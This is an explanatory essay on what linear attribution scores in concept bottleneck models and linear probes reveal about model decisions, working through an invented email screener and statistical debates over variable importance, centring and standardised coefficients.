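# What linear attribution scores can and cannot tell overseers about model decisions

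## What a linear attribution score is

A linear attribution score is the amount that one quantity adds to a model's output when the model computes that output as a weighted sum. The model multiplies each quantity by a fixed weight, adds up the products and acts on the total. Some systems then list the products, largest first, as the explanation of the decision. The reader is often an overseer, meaning a person or body, such as an auditor, regulator, reviewer or user, that must judge a model's decision without having built the model.

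In symbols:

s = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

The score is s. Each xⱼ is an activation, the value of one quantity inside the model on a given input. Each wⱼ is a weight, a number learned in training that stays the same for every input. The product wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of quantity j. The bias b is a constant that belongs to no quantity. A quantity that has a human-readable name, such as "time pressure", is called a concept. Apart from the vocabulary, this is the formula for ordinary linear regression, and statisticians debated how to interpret its terms decades before anyone applied it to large neural networks.

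### An email screener

Suppose a company runs a screener that flags an email as suspicious whenever s is above 0. The bias is −1.0, and there are three concepts, whose activations run from 0 (no sign of it) to 1 (unmistakable). For one incoming message the numbers are:

| Concept | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Payment request | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
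| Known sender | −1.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The score is −1.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.1, and the screener flags the message. "Known sender" has a negative weight, so signs of past dealings with the sender lower the score. A message with all three activations at zero would score −1.0 and go through.

Many models convert a score like this into a probability, and the score before conversion is called the logit. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual conversion is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and the score of 1.1 becomes about 75%. The contributions add up only on the logit scale, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. Subtracting the 1.5 for "payment request" from 1.1 lowers the probability from 75% to 40%, but subtracting it from a score of 4.0 lowers the probability only from 98% to 92%.

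A model that chooses among many options has its own weights, bias and logit for each option. Each concept therefore makes a separate contribution to each option's logit, and an explanation has to state which option it concerns. In the image classifier from *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for example, each class score splits into signed concept contributions plus a bias for that class.

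### Two kinds of system that produce such a sum

A concept bottleneck model computes its output in two steps. A first network estimates the values of concepts that people chose in advance, and a second function computes the output from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes this design, in which the training examples carry labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. The paper's bird classifier estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph, and a single linear layer turns the estimates into scores for 200 species, so each species score is a sum of contributions. The last step is often linear, but it doesn't have to be. The paper's knee x-ray model estimates ten clinical concepts and passes them to a small non-linear network, so the severity grade is not a sum of weight-times-activation terms for those concepts.

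In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a real counterpart to the invented screener, a concept bottleneck model that classifies emails as fraudulent or legitimate with 92.3% accuracy on test emails. It has six concepts, including "time pressure", and a linear last step. Unlike the invented screener, it has no bias term, and a positive score means "legitimate". Its activations also run from −1 to 1, so a concept the model classifies as absent still contributes to the score.

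The ranked display comes from work such as *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which converts an existing image classifier into a concept bottleneck model without hand-labelled concepts. Its version for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, has 4,505 concepts, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each category. The researchers rescale every activation so that it averages zero over the training images, multiply it by its weight, and draw the contributions with the largest absolute values as a bar chart. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the top bar is "a red head". Another bar, "NOT a rosy breast", shows a positive contribution because the concept's activation is below average, and therefore negative, and its weight is also negative. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail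 and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a language model by putting an additive concept layer into Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

A linear probe applies the same formula to a trained model without changing the model, and Alain and Bengio (2016) compare it to a thermometer for that reason. Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed recording the activations at some layer of a network and fitting a separate linear classifier to them. To build a probe for grammar, a researcher runs many sentences through a language model, stores the activations at the last token (roughly, the last word or punctuation mark) and labels each sentence 1 or 0. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this method. Safety researchers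 use probes to detect harmful or dishonest text. The probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) follows the same rule as the email screener. It computes weights times activations plus a bias at each token, and a result above 0 counts as a sign of such text.

A probe's sum differs from a concept model's in two ways. First, the activations that go into it usually have no names. A layer of a large language model may have thousands of them, so the raw contributions are listed only by unit number until someone works out what the units stand for. Second, the sum produces the alarm, but the model's answer comes from the rest of the network, which may or may not use what the probe picks up. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation about its own probes.

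### Standard deviation, correlation and collinearity

Most disputes about contributions turn on how the activations behave across many inputs, and three statistical terms describe that behaviour.

The standard deviation of a variable measures how far its values typically lie from their average. If "time pressure" has activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on five emails, the average is 0.5. The squared distances from 0.5 average 0.08, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.28. A concept with the same activation on every email has a standard deviation of zero, however high that activation is.

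Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship. To calculate it, we measure how far each activation is above or below its average for each email and multiply the two differences. We then average these products over all emails and divide by both standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 if the two activations rise and fall together, near −1 if one rises as the other falls, and near 0 if they have little or no linear relationship. For example, *Prediction equations of forced oscillation technique*, a paper on lung testing, reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 between age, weight and height among 291 children aged four to twelve.

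Collinearity is correlation among the variables of a linear model so strong that one can be largely predicted from the others. It can involve just two variables. When Bogani and colleagues chose concepts for their email model, they found that the labels "fear" and "authority" almost always occurred in the same messages, and merged them into one concept. Collinearity can also involve several variables. If a fourth concept in the screener, "urgent payment", were always close to the average of "time pressure" and "payment request", those two together would predict it almost perfectly. Its correlation with either one alone might be only moderate, so checking the concepts in pairs could miss the collinearity.

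All three terms describe a collection of inputs. A single email has activations and contributions but no correlations, so the contribution table for the flagged message would look the same whether "time pressure" and "payment request" occur together nearly always or almost never in the company's mail.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

The terms add up to the score. Anyone with the weights, the activations and the bias can check this by arithmetic, without further assumptions. It holds regardless of whether the screener is good or a particular flag is correct, and it would hold even if the weights were random.

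Oikarinen and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques for explaining individual decisions of opaque models, rely on local approximations and so are not always accurate about the model they describe. Linear attribution scores need no such approximation because the model's last step is already linear.

The guarantee is also narrow. It holds only if the bias is included. The three contributions in the email example add up to 2.1, so a reader who sees only the concepts will be off by 1.0. The guarantee also covers only the step from the activations to the score. An earlier part of the screener, which in a concept bottleneck model is usually a large neural network, turns the words of the message into 0.9 for "time pressure", and no term of the sum describes how.

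### What an overseer may want to know

Bogani and colleagues told people who used their email model that the displayed concepts show "which aspects of the email led the system to produce its classification". This is a natural description, and readers can take it as the answer to at least four different questions.

- **What drove this case?** A customer whose email never arrived wants to know why, and so does an applicant whom a bank has turned down. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, works through a loan model of this kind. One applicant, a young man asking for a fairly large loan over a long period, gets a predicted chance of success of 48%. Which terms were mainly responsible? Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist with the same sort of question about one x-ray: did the model take the space in the knee joint to be too narrow?

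- **What does the model rely on in general?** An auditor who has to approve the screener for a year's mail cares little about one message. Rousseeuw's opening example is a formula that predicts a car's horsepower from its top speed, length and engine displacement, and the question is which of the three has the biggest effect on the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues keep this apart from the explanation of single decisions. For the general picture they draw the weights themselves, for instance those that lead from "citrus fruit" to both "orange" and "lemon".

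- **What would change the outcome?** This can mean resetting a number inside the model. Oikarinen and colleagues took a photograph that their model had wrongly classed as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, set the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, and got the right answer, a strainer. Or it can mean giving the model a different input. Rousseeuw shows that the applicant with the 48% could reach 89% by naming another purpose for the loan, choosing a shorter term and having his mother fill in the form. Or someone may be asking about the world, where the answer can be different again. Koh and colleagues stress that their own experiments change only the model's estimate of a concept. Swelling may help a model to predict arthritis, but causing a knee to swell would not give the patient arthritis.

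- **Is a forbidden factor in use?** Regulators and courts often care about this more than about any ranking. In Rousseeuw's loan model the applicant's sex and age are terms of the sum, with bars of their own, and the model rates women as the more reliable borrowers. The email screener is harder to judge. Suppose company policy forbids it to treat senders differently by nationality. Its list has three entries, none of them is called "nationality", and the overseer has to decide whether that is enough to sign off on.

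## Different meanings of "important" in a linear model

The contribution table for the flagged email lists "time pressure" first, but sorting the same three concepts by weight puts "payment request" first. Both orders are correct because "important" can mean several things, even in a model as simple as a weighted sum. An overseer who doesn't know which meaning a list follows can easily use it to answer the wrong question.

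### Achen's three kinds of importance

The political scientist Christopher Achen gave a chapter of *Interpreting and Using Regression* (1982) to the importance of a variable. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, a review of the measures that statisticians have proposed, describes the three kinds that Achen distinguished. In the notation of the email screener they are:

theoretical importance = wⱼ

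level importance = wⱼ × mean(xⱼ)

dispersion importance = wⱼ × SD(xⱼ)

Theoretical importance is the raw weight, which is the change in the score when one activation rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Achen accepted it as a measure only for variables with a natural scale, because a weight depends on the unit. For example, recording a person's height in metres instead of centimetres makes its weight a hundred times larger. The screener's concepts all run from 0 to 1, which at least looks like a common scale.

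Level importance is a concept's weight multiplied by its average activation. It measures how much the concept adds to the score of an average case. In the screener, the average score is the sum of all the concepts' level importances plus the bias.

Dispersion importance is a concept's weight multiplied by its standard deviation. It measures how far the concept typically moves the score up or down from one email to the next. Achen's version, the standardised coefficient, also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every variable. Achen thought that researchers are seldom interested in dispersion and so report this coefficient far too often. Other statisticians object to standardising for different reasons.

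The contribution in an attribution list, weight times activation, is level importance for a single case, with this email's activation in place of the average. If a company stores the contribution lists for a year of mail and averages the entries for "time pressure", it gets that concept's level importance. The standard deviation of the same entries is the concept's dispersion importance, apart from the sign, and a single list contains neither number. In *The Importance of Variable Importance*, Coleman (2022) applies Achen's division to current methods and classes SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, as a measure of level.

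### Four rankings of the email concepts

Suppose the screener's log gives the following averages and standard deviations. The weights and the contributions to the flagged message are the same as before.

| Concept | Mean | SD | Weight | Contribution | Level | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Payment request | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
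| Known sender | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

Nearly all of this company's mail sounds urgent, and few messages ask for money. If we ignore the signs and sort by size, we get four different orders:

| Ranked by | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Payment request | Time pressure | Known sender |
| Contribution | Time pressure | Payment request | Known sender |
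| Level | Time pressure | Known sender | Payment request |
| Dispersion | Payment request | Known sender | Time pressure |

Ranking concepts by contribution shows a customer what drove this case. "Time pressure" added 1.8 to the score, more than any other concept. But an average email gets 1.6 from the same concept, so "time pressure" will head the list for most messages, including those that go through. A customer who wants to know why this email was stopped when others weren't may find the ranking unhelpful.

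The ranking by weight is the relevant one for asking what would change the outcome. The message scored 1.1 and would go through at 0. To reach 0, either "payment request" would have to fall by 1.1/3.0, or about 0.37, or "time pressure" would have to fall by 0.55. "Known sender" would have to rise by 0.73, which is impossible because it is already at 0.8 and can't go above 1. The weights show how much the score changes per unit of each activation, but someone still has to check how far each activation can move. The weights also don't show which words the sender would have to rewrite.

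What the model relies on in general depends on which meaning of importance the auditor uses, since "time pressure" matters most by level and least by dispersion. If the company deleted that term and changed nothing else, the average score would fall from 0 to −1.6 and the screener would flag far fewer messages. If the company instead fixed the concept at its average of 0.8 for every email, a typical score would move by only about 0.2 and most decisions would stay the same. Level is therefore the better guide to why the screener flags as much mail as it does. Despite Achen's low opinion of it, dispersion is more useful for finding which concept separates the flagged mail from the rest.

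None of the four rankings shows whether the model uses a forbidden factor such as nationality, because they include only the terms in the sum.

### Validity and usefulness

Achen's measures need only the weights and some facts about each variable by itself. Richard Darlington had discussed two others in a 1968 review, and these also depend on how the variables go together. Validity is the correlation between a variable and the outcome, with all other variables left out of account. Usefulness is the loss of explained variance when the variable is dropped:

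usefulnessⱼ = R²(all variables) − R²(all variables except j)

*Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression*, a teaching page, uses an example that predicts college grades from school grades, an admissions test and letters of recommendation. Together, these three explain about 40% of the variation in college grades. The usefulness of the letters is how much that 40% shrinks when we refit the model without them.

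If the outcome is whether an email really was fraudulent, the two measures describe fraud in the company's mail. To learn about the screener, the overseer should use the screener's own score as the outcome instead. The three concepts then explain all the variation in that score, so R² starts at 1.

If the concepts are uncorrelated, there is little to argue about. The squared validity of a concept equals its usefulness, and both equal its squared dispersion importance as a share of the total: 59.8% for "payment request", 33.6% for "known sender" and 6.6% for "time pressure". Now suppose that "time pressure" and "payment request" have a correlation of 0.8, while "known sender" is unrelated to either. The weights, means and standard deviations stay the same, so all four rankings above stay the same too. Darlington's measures become:

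| Concept | Validity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.76 | 2% |
| Payment request | 0.85 | 16% |
| Known sender | −0.50 | 25% |

"Time pressure" ranks a close second by validity but is almost worthless by usefulness. "Known sender" ranks last by validity and first by usefulness. The score rises and falls with "time pressure" largely because urgent messages now tend to be the ones that ask for money, so "payment request" can replace it in a formula that leaves it out, while no other feature can replace "known sender".

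*Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012), a guidebook for social scientists, matches each measure it discusses to a research question. The plain correlation is for finding out how strongly, and in which direction, a variable goes with the outcome when nothing else is considered. Usefulness suits someone who wants to save the cost of measuring a variable and needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose without it. Many researchers rank variables by usefulness without knowing the term, because, as Grömping points out, sorting them by t-values or p-values gives the same order.

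Usefulness can also mislead overseers. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) study a general version of it, the increase in prediction error when a variable is left out. If one variable exactly duplicates another, leaving it out doesn't increase the error, so its usefulness is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that a user will conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on the variable, even though its weight may be large.

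Validity comes closest to helping with the forbidden factor, because we can calculate a variable's correlation with the score even if the variable isn't in the model. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what it means for a variable to be irrelevant. It can be functionally irrelevant, meaning that the prediction formula doesn't depend on it anywhere, or statistically irrelevant, meaning that it is independent of the prediction across the population. For a protected attribute, statistical irrelevance is the fairness criterion known as demographic parity.

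The two can differ in the screener. Its final sum has no term for nationality, so nationality is functionally irrelevant in that step. But if the company has had few dealings abroad, foreign senders get low activations on "known sender", so their scores run higher and the screener stops more of their mail. To detect this, the overseer has to learn the nationality of a sample of senders and compare their scores. Whether a difference breaks the policy depends on whether the policy forbids using nationality or forbids treating nationalities unequally, and the overseer can't determine that from any measure of importance.

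### Does the word have one meaning?

Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, mention the statistician's "longstanding investigation of the term and idea" of relative importance. Kruskal (1984), in *Concepts of relative importance*, wrote that questions about it arise throughout science, technology and national life. Kruskal and Majors tested the breadth of that claim in 1989 with a sample of published articles. By Grömping's account, the fields sampled included chemistry, genetics, medicine, economics, banking, psychology, legal studies, political science and history.

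Paper titles from the decade or so before the survey used "relative importance" in different senses, and a reader has to work out which is meant from the subject. One paper compares the relative importance of glucose and trehalose, two sugars, in feeding a locust's nervous system. Another compares the relative importance of heredity and family environment as influences on obesity. The locust title reads like a question about level, or how much of the nourishment comes from each sugar, while the obesity title reads more like a question about dispersion, or why some people are fatter than others.

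Many statisticians have concluded that "variable importance" has no single meaning. Nathans and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the term isn't meaningful by itself and that researchers who use it at all should name the metric. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote with approval a remark by Hama, Mase and Owen that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". Raskutti and colleagues treat feature importance as a family of questions, and argue that a benchmark comparing two methods makes sense only if both address the same question.

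A milder view is that the trouble arises only when the variables are correlated. Arthur Goldberger wrote in a 1964 textbook that the contribution of any one variable then "remains inherently ambiguous". Han and Leitner (1994) recount in *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Multiple Regression* that Darlington called the idea of an "independent contribution to variance" meaningless in that situation. Grömping wrote in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) that uncorrelated variables allow "a simple and unique answer".

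That is right for measures that divide up variance, but we may not want to divide variance. The four rankings of the email concepts don't use correlations, so they would differ just as much if the three concepts were independent. They differ because a weight, an average and a standard deviation measure different properties of the model and its mail. Correlation adds a further difference, between validity and usefulness.

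When a model isn't purely additive, measures of predictive value can disagree even if the variables are independent. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) has an example in which two variables affect the outcome only in combination. Neither predicts anything by itself, so both have a marginal importance of zero, yet the prediction fails without them. The paper recommends marginal importance for screening variables or looking for a cheap substitute measurement. For deciding only whether a variable belongs in the prediction at all, it recommends a yes-or-no measure that ignores the size of the effect.

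### Choosing a measure by axioms

Some researchers argue that there is only one right measure of importance. They list conditions they think any sensible measure should meet, then prove that only one measure meets them.

The best-known result of this kind is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. In regression the variables are the players and R² is usually the prize. Each variable receives its average addition to R² over all the orders in which the variables could enter the model. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, set out the four axioms:

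- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two variables that add equally to every subset of the others get equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two prizes together, each variable's shares add as well.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) quotes a suggestion, based on this uniqueness, that it "might be the only legally compliant method" where the law demands an explanation.

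The axioms determine a unique way to divide a total, but they leave open which total to divide. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, defend Shapley values but grant that no unique method exists. They argue at length about the measure of fit, because models of yes-or-no outcomes and counts have no generally accepted counterpart to R². They also note that the machine-learning literature often divides up predictions instead, which is a different exercise. The same four axioms can therefore lead to either notion of importance. Dividing R² gives a measure of dispersion, while dividing the score of one email gives a result on the level side of Achen's distinction, where Coleman put it.

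The axioms are also open to dispute. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should add up to a total, or why a variable's performance in dozens of bad submodels should count. They propose three other conditions. A variable should have zero importance exactly when the regression function doesn't depend on it. Correlation with other variables shouldn't affect its importance. In a linear model, its importance should equal its squared weight. They call this last condition debatable, and it assumes a definition of importance for linear models instead of deriving one.

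In the email screener, the choice of measure changes the ranking. With uncorrelated concepts, Shapley shares of R² put "payment request" first, "known sender" second and "time pressure" last, while squared weights put "time pressure" second and "known sender" last. Axioms support each ranking, and the two disagree in the same way as Achen's dispersion and theoretical importance. John Pratt's 1987 axioms single out another measure. *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, 1998) examines that measure and the complaint that its results are counterintuitive. Axioms are still useful because they make people state what they want from a measure, but choosing a set of axioms already involves choosing which question to answer. Grömping found in 2015 that the measures still had "no convincing theoretical basis".

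Reyero Lobo and colleagues call importance inherently subjective and propose a single minimal axiom, under which a variable has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide. Shapley values violate this axiom. In a simulation with two correlated variables, only one of which affected the outcome, both received credit. For variables with non-zero importance, Reyero Lobo and colleagues let the choice of score depend on its purpose. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each adds should score both lower for that overlap, but someone who only wants good predictors need not. In the email screener, all three concepts have non-zero weights and none duplicates the others, so the axiom counts all three as important but does not rank them.

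## Changing the units and the zero point

The builders of the email screener recorded every concept on a scale from 0 to 1. They could have used percentages, or recorded how unfamiliar a sender is instead of how familiar. The weights and the bias can compensate for either change and keep every decision the same, but the explanation may still change. Before an overseer treats a contribution as a fact about the model, it helps to know which numbers depend on how the information was recorded.

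### What recoding does to a contribution

Suppose the builders multiply one activation by a constant c. They can keep every score the same by dividing its weight by c, and then

(w/c)(cx) = wx

so the contribution stays the same too. With "time pressure" in percentages, the flagged email has an activation of 90 instead of 0.9 and the weight is 0.02 instead of 2.0, but the contribution is still 1.8. Contributions have an advantage here over raw weights, whose ranking anyone can rearrange by choosing different units.

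Moving the zero point is another matter. If the builders subtract a constant a from the activation, so that x′ = x − a, then

wx = w(x′ + a) = wx′ + wa

The weight stays the same, but the contribution drops by wa, so the bias must rise by wa to keep the score unchanged.

We can replace "known sender", with activation x, with "unknown sender", whose activation u is 1 − x. The old term, −1.5x, becomes −1.5(1 − u), or −1.5 + 1.5u. The weight is now +1.5, and the bias goes from −1.0 to −2.5. The flagged email has u = 0.2, so the feature's contribution changes from −1.2 to +0.3. The email's score is still −2.5 + 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, and every other email also keeps its score. But the sender's history, which used to count against flagging this email, now appears as a reason for flagging it.

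Real systems differ in where they put zero. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Bogani and colleagues use, a completely absent concept contributes the negative of its weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would contribute nothing, and their model would need a bias term to make the same decisions. Whether a concept's absence appears among the reasons for a decision therefore depends on the scale.

By choosing the three zero points, someone could give the flagged email any three contributions and adjust the bias to keep the total score the same. But these choices don't affect the difference between two emails' contributions from the same concept. If "time pressure" is 0.9 in one email and 0.4 in another, it contributes 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0 more to the first email's score wherever the zero is, because the zero point cancels when we subtract.

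Centred contributions make use of this. They replace wx with w(x − m), where m is the concept's average activation. If we recode the activation as cx + a, the average becomes cm + a and the weight becomes w/c, so

(w/c)[(cx + a) − (cm + a)] = w(x − m)

The centred contribution survives a change of unit, a change of zero and both together, including the switch from "known" to "unknown" (c = −1 and a = 1). For the flagged email:

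| | Original coding | With "unknown sender" | Centred, either coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Payment request | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Known or unknown sender | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Constant | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Score | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The constant in the last column is the score of an average email, which is 0 at this company. "Time pressure" has dropped from first to last in the list, and "payment request" now accounts for more than the whole difference between this email's score and the average.

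### Zero or average?

Both kinds of contribution correctly predict what happens if we intervene on the model. Setting "time pressure" to zero lowers the score by 1.8, to −0.7, and the message goes through. Setting it to its average lowers the score by only 0.2, to 0.9, and the screener still flags the message. So we cannot say whether the screener flagged the message because of time pressure until we specify what level of time pressure we are comparing it with.

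Zero is sometimes the natural value to compare against. An email with "payment request" at 0 doesn't ask for money, like most of this company's mail, and a customer can sensibly ask whether the message would have gone through without the request. Zero is a much stranger comparison for "time pressure", which has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An activation of zero is eight standard deviations below average, and the company may never have received such an email.

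Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, criticizes zeros of this kind, such as an age of 0 years or a 0 on a survey scale that runs from 1 to 7. They do more harm in a model that also multiplies variables together, because moving the zero then changes weights as well as the bias. Gelman's example predicts party identification from a 1992 survey of American voters, with higher numbers for Republicans. The model includes a term for income times political ideology. In the original coding, income has a coefficient of −0.43, as if richer people leaned Democratic. After centring and rescaling, the coefficient is +0.41. Both are right, but the negative coefficient applies to someone whose ideology is 0, which is outside the scale of 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). At 4, the middle of the scale, the original equation gives −0.43 + 4 × 0.15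 = +0.17 for each step in income.

Averages depend on the inputs used to calculate them. If the screener's vendor had used another company's mail, in which "time pressure" averages 0.3, the centred contribution of "time pressure" to the flagged email would be 1.2, equal to that of "payment request". The image classifier of Yan and colleagues subtracts each concept's average over the training images and divides by the standard deviation before it applies the weights. Its contributions are therefore already centred, and they compare each new photograph with the average training image, even if the photographs in later use are very different. An average is still better than an arbitrary zero, because an overseer can ask where it came from and whether it suits the question.

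### Models that choose among several options

A model with more than two options usually turns their logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

Here sₖ is the logit of option k, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose we add the same vector v, which has one number for each concept, to every option's weights. Every logit then changes by the same amount, Σ vⱼxⱼ. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by exp(Σ vⱼxⱼ), which cancels, so no probability changes for any input. But concept j's contribution to option k changes from wₖⱼxⱼ to (wₖⱼ + vⱼ)xⱼ, and vⱼ can be any number.

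Written as a softmax model, the email screener has two options, "flag" with the same weights as before and "deliver" with weights of zero and a logit that is always 0. For the flagged message the logits are 1.1 and 0, which gives "flag" its 75%. Subtracting the weights of "flag" from both options leaves "flag" with three zero weights and a logit of −1.0, and "deliver" with weights of −2.0, −3.0 and 1.5 and a logit of −2.1. The probability of "flag" is still 75%, but every concept's contribution to "flag" is now zero, so a ranked list for that option would be empty.

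The contrast between two options doesn't have this problem:

(wₖⱼ + vⱼ)xⱼ − (wₗⱼ + vⱼ)xⱼ = (wₖⱼ − wₗⱼ)xⱼ

In both versions of the screener, "time pressure" contributes 1.8 more to "flag" than to "deliver". This contrast still depends on the zero point of the activation, so it needs centring as well. The quantity (wₖⱼ − wₗⱼ)(xⱼ − mⱼ) stays fixed under all the changes described so far.

When there are three or more options, someone has to choose which alternative to compare the decision with. Suppose a larger screener can block a message, hold it for review or deliver it. "Time pressure" contributes 1.8 to "block", 1.7 to "hold" and 0 to "deliver", and "payment request" contributes 1.5, 0.5 and 0. "Time pressure" is then the main reason the screener blocked the message instead of delivering it. But the main reason it blocked the message instead of holding it is "payment request", which contributes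 1.0 to that difference, while "time pressure" contributes only 0.1. A customer whose email was blocked probably wants the comparison with "deliver", while a reviewer who never got to see the email may want the comparison with "hold".

The classifier of Yan and colleagues standardises the concepts, so changing the unit or zero point of the concept responses does not change their contributions to a class score. But adding the same vector to the weights of all classes would still change every contribution without changing the chosen class.

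### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Centring makes single cases comparable, but comparing whole variables is harder because raw weights depend on units. One common requirement Grömping lists is that an importance measure should not depend on the choice of unit. Of the measures Grömping reviews, only the raw coefficient fails this requirement.

The standardised coefficient stays the same when the units change, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation grows. It has nevertheless had critics since at least 1961. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* gives the main complaint, which is that these coefficients "confound estimates of the relationships between variables with the sample variances thereof". *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of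 effect* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) addressed epidemiologists. The objection is easy to understand in that field, because the effect of a given dose on a patient shouldn't depend on how widely doses varied among the people in the study.

Gary King's objection, also from 1986, concerns comparisons between datasets. As Gelman summarises it, a change in a variable's range changes its rescaled coefficient even if the regression stays the same. Suppose a second company installs an identical copy of the screener, and "time pressure" has a standard deviation of 0.4 in its mail, compared with 0.1 at the first company. The rescaled coefficient is then 0.8 at the second company and 0.2 at the first. An auditor who had only these two numbers might well report that the second screener relies four times as heavily on time pressure, although both screeners have the same weights.

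Johan Bring added a subtler objection in 1994. A weight measures the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed, but an ordinary standard deviation measures how much that variable varies when the others vary too. Multiplying them therefore mixes two different situations. If "time pressure" and "payment request" have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of "time pressure" falls from 0.1 across all emails to about 0.06 among emails with the same "payment request" value (assuming that the spread is the same at every level). Grömping agrees with Bring and considers the standard deviation an artificial element in the formula.

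Gelman accepts these limits but still recommends standardising by default, because researchers will compare coefficients whatever statisticians advise, and the usual alternative is to leave each variable in the data file's units. In the voter survey's original coding, being black has a coefficient of −0.98 and the parents' party has one of 0.49, but this compares a full change of category with a single step on a five-point scale. After rescaling, the parents' party has the larger coefficient in magnitude, at 1.66.

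Gelman divides by two standard deviations instead of one to make other variables comparable with yes-or-no variables. A variable that is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from no to yes is a move of two standard deviations. If we leave such variables alone and divide the others by one standard deviation, the yes-or-no variables look twice as important as they should. The method is less accurate for rare categories. When only 10% of cases are a yes, two standard deviations come to 0.6, so going from no to yes is still a larger move than the two-standard-deviation moves we compare it with.

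*A Note On Standardized Coefficients as Structural Parameters* offers a more principled defence. It argues that the reasoning against comparing standardised coefficients across populations is usually "specious", and that theory sometimes requires exactly that comparison. On this view, the choice of units depends on which scale suits the variable. If a theory held that a person's income matters only relative to other people's, for example, the standard deviation would arguably be the right unit.

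Part of this dispute doesn't apply to an overseer, because the screener's weights are known exactly and nobody is estimating the effect of anything on the world. King's objection still applies, and it seems decisive against comparing two installations or two years of mail by standardised coefficients alone. Within one company's mail, standardised coefficients are useful if the overseer reads them as describing the screener together with that mail.

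### When training penalises large weights

All of this assumes that a weight adjusts freely to a change of units, which it does if training only minimises error. But for many models, training also penalises large weights, which guards against fitting noise in the training data. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, the lasso adds a multiple of their absolute values, and the elastic net adds both. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, so people often use it to get short explanations from a model with thousands of concepts.

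The effect of units is easiest to see with ridge regression and a single centred concept. Let σ² be the variance of the concept (the square of its standard deviation), β the weight that training would choose without a penalty, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training minimises σ²(w − β)² + λw², and the solution is

w = β × σ² / (σ² + λ)

Suppose "time pressure" has an unpenalised weight β of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ is 0.01. Then σ² is also 0.01, and the penalty halves the weight to 1.0. Recording the same concept in percentages changes the unpenalised weight to 0.02 and σ² to 100, so the same penalty leaves the weight almost unchanged, equivalent to 2.0 on the old scale. For the flagged email, time pressure contributes 0.9 in the first model and 1.8 in the second. Centring doesn't remove this difference, because the change of units has produced a different model, which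 will make different decisions on some emails.

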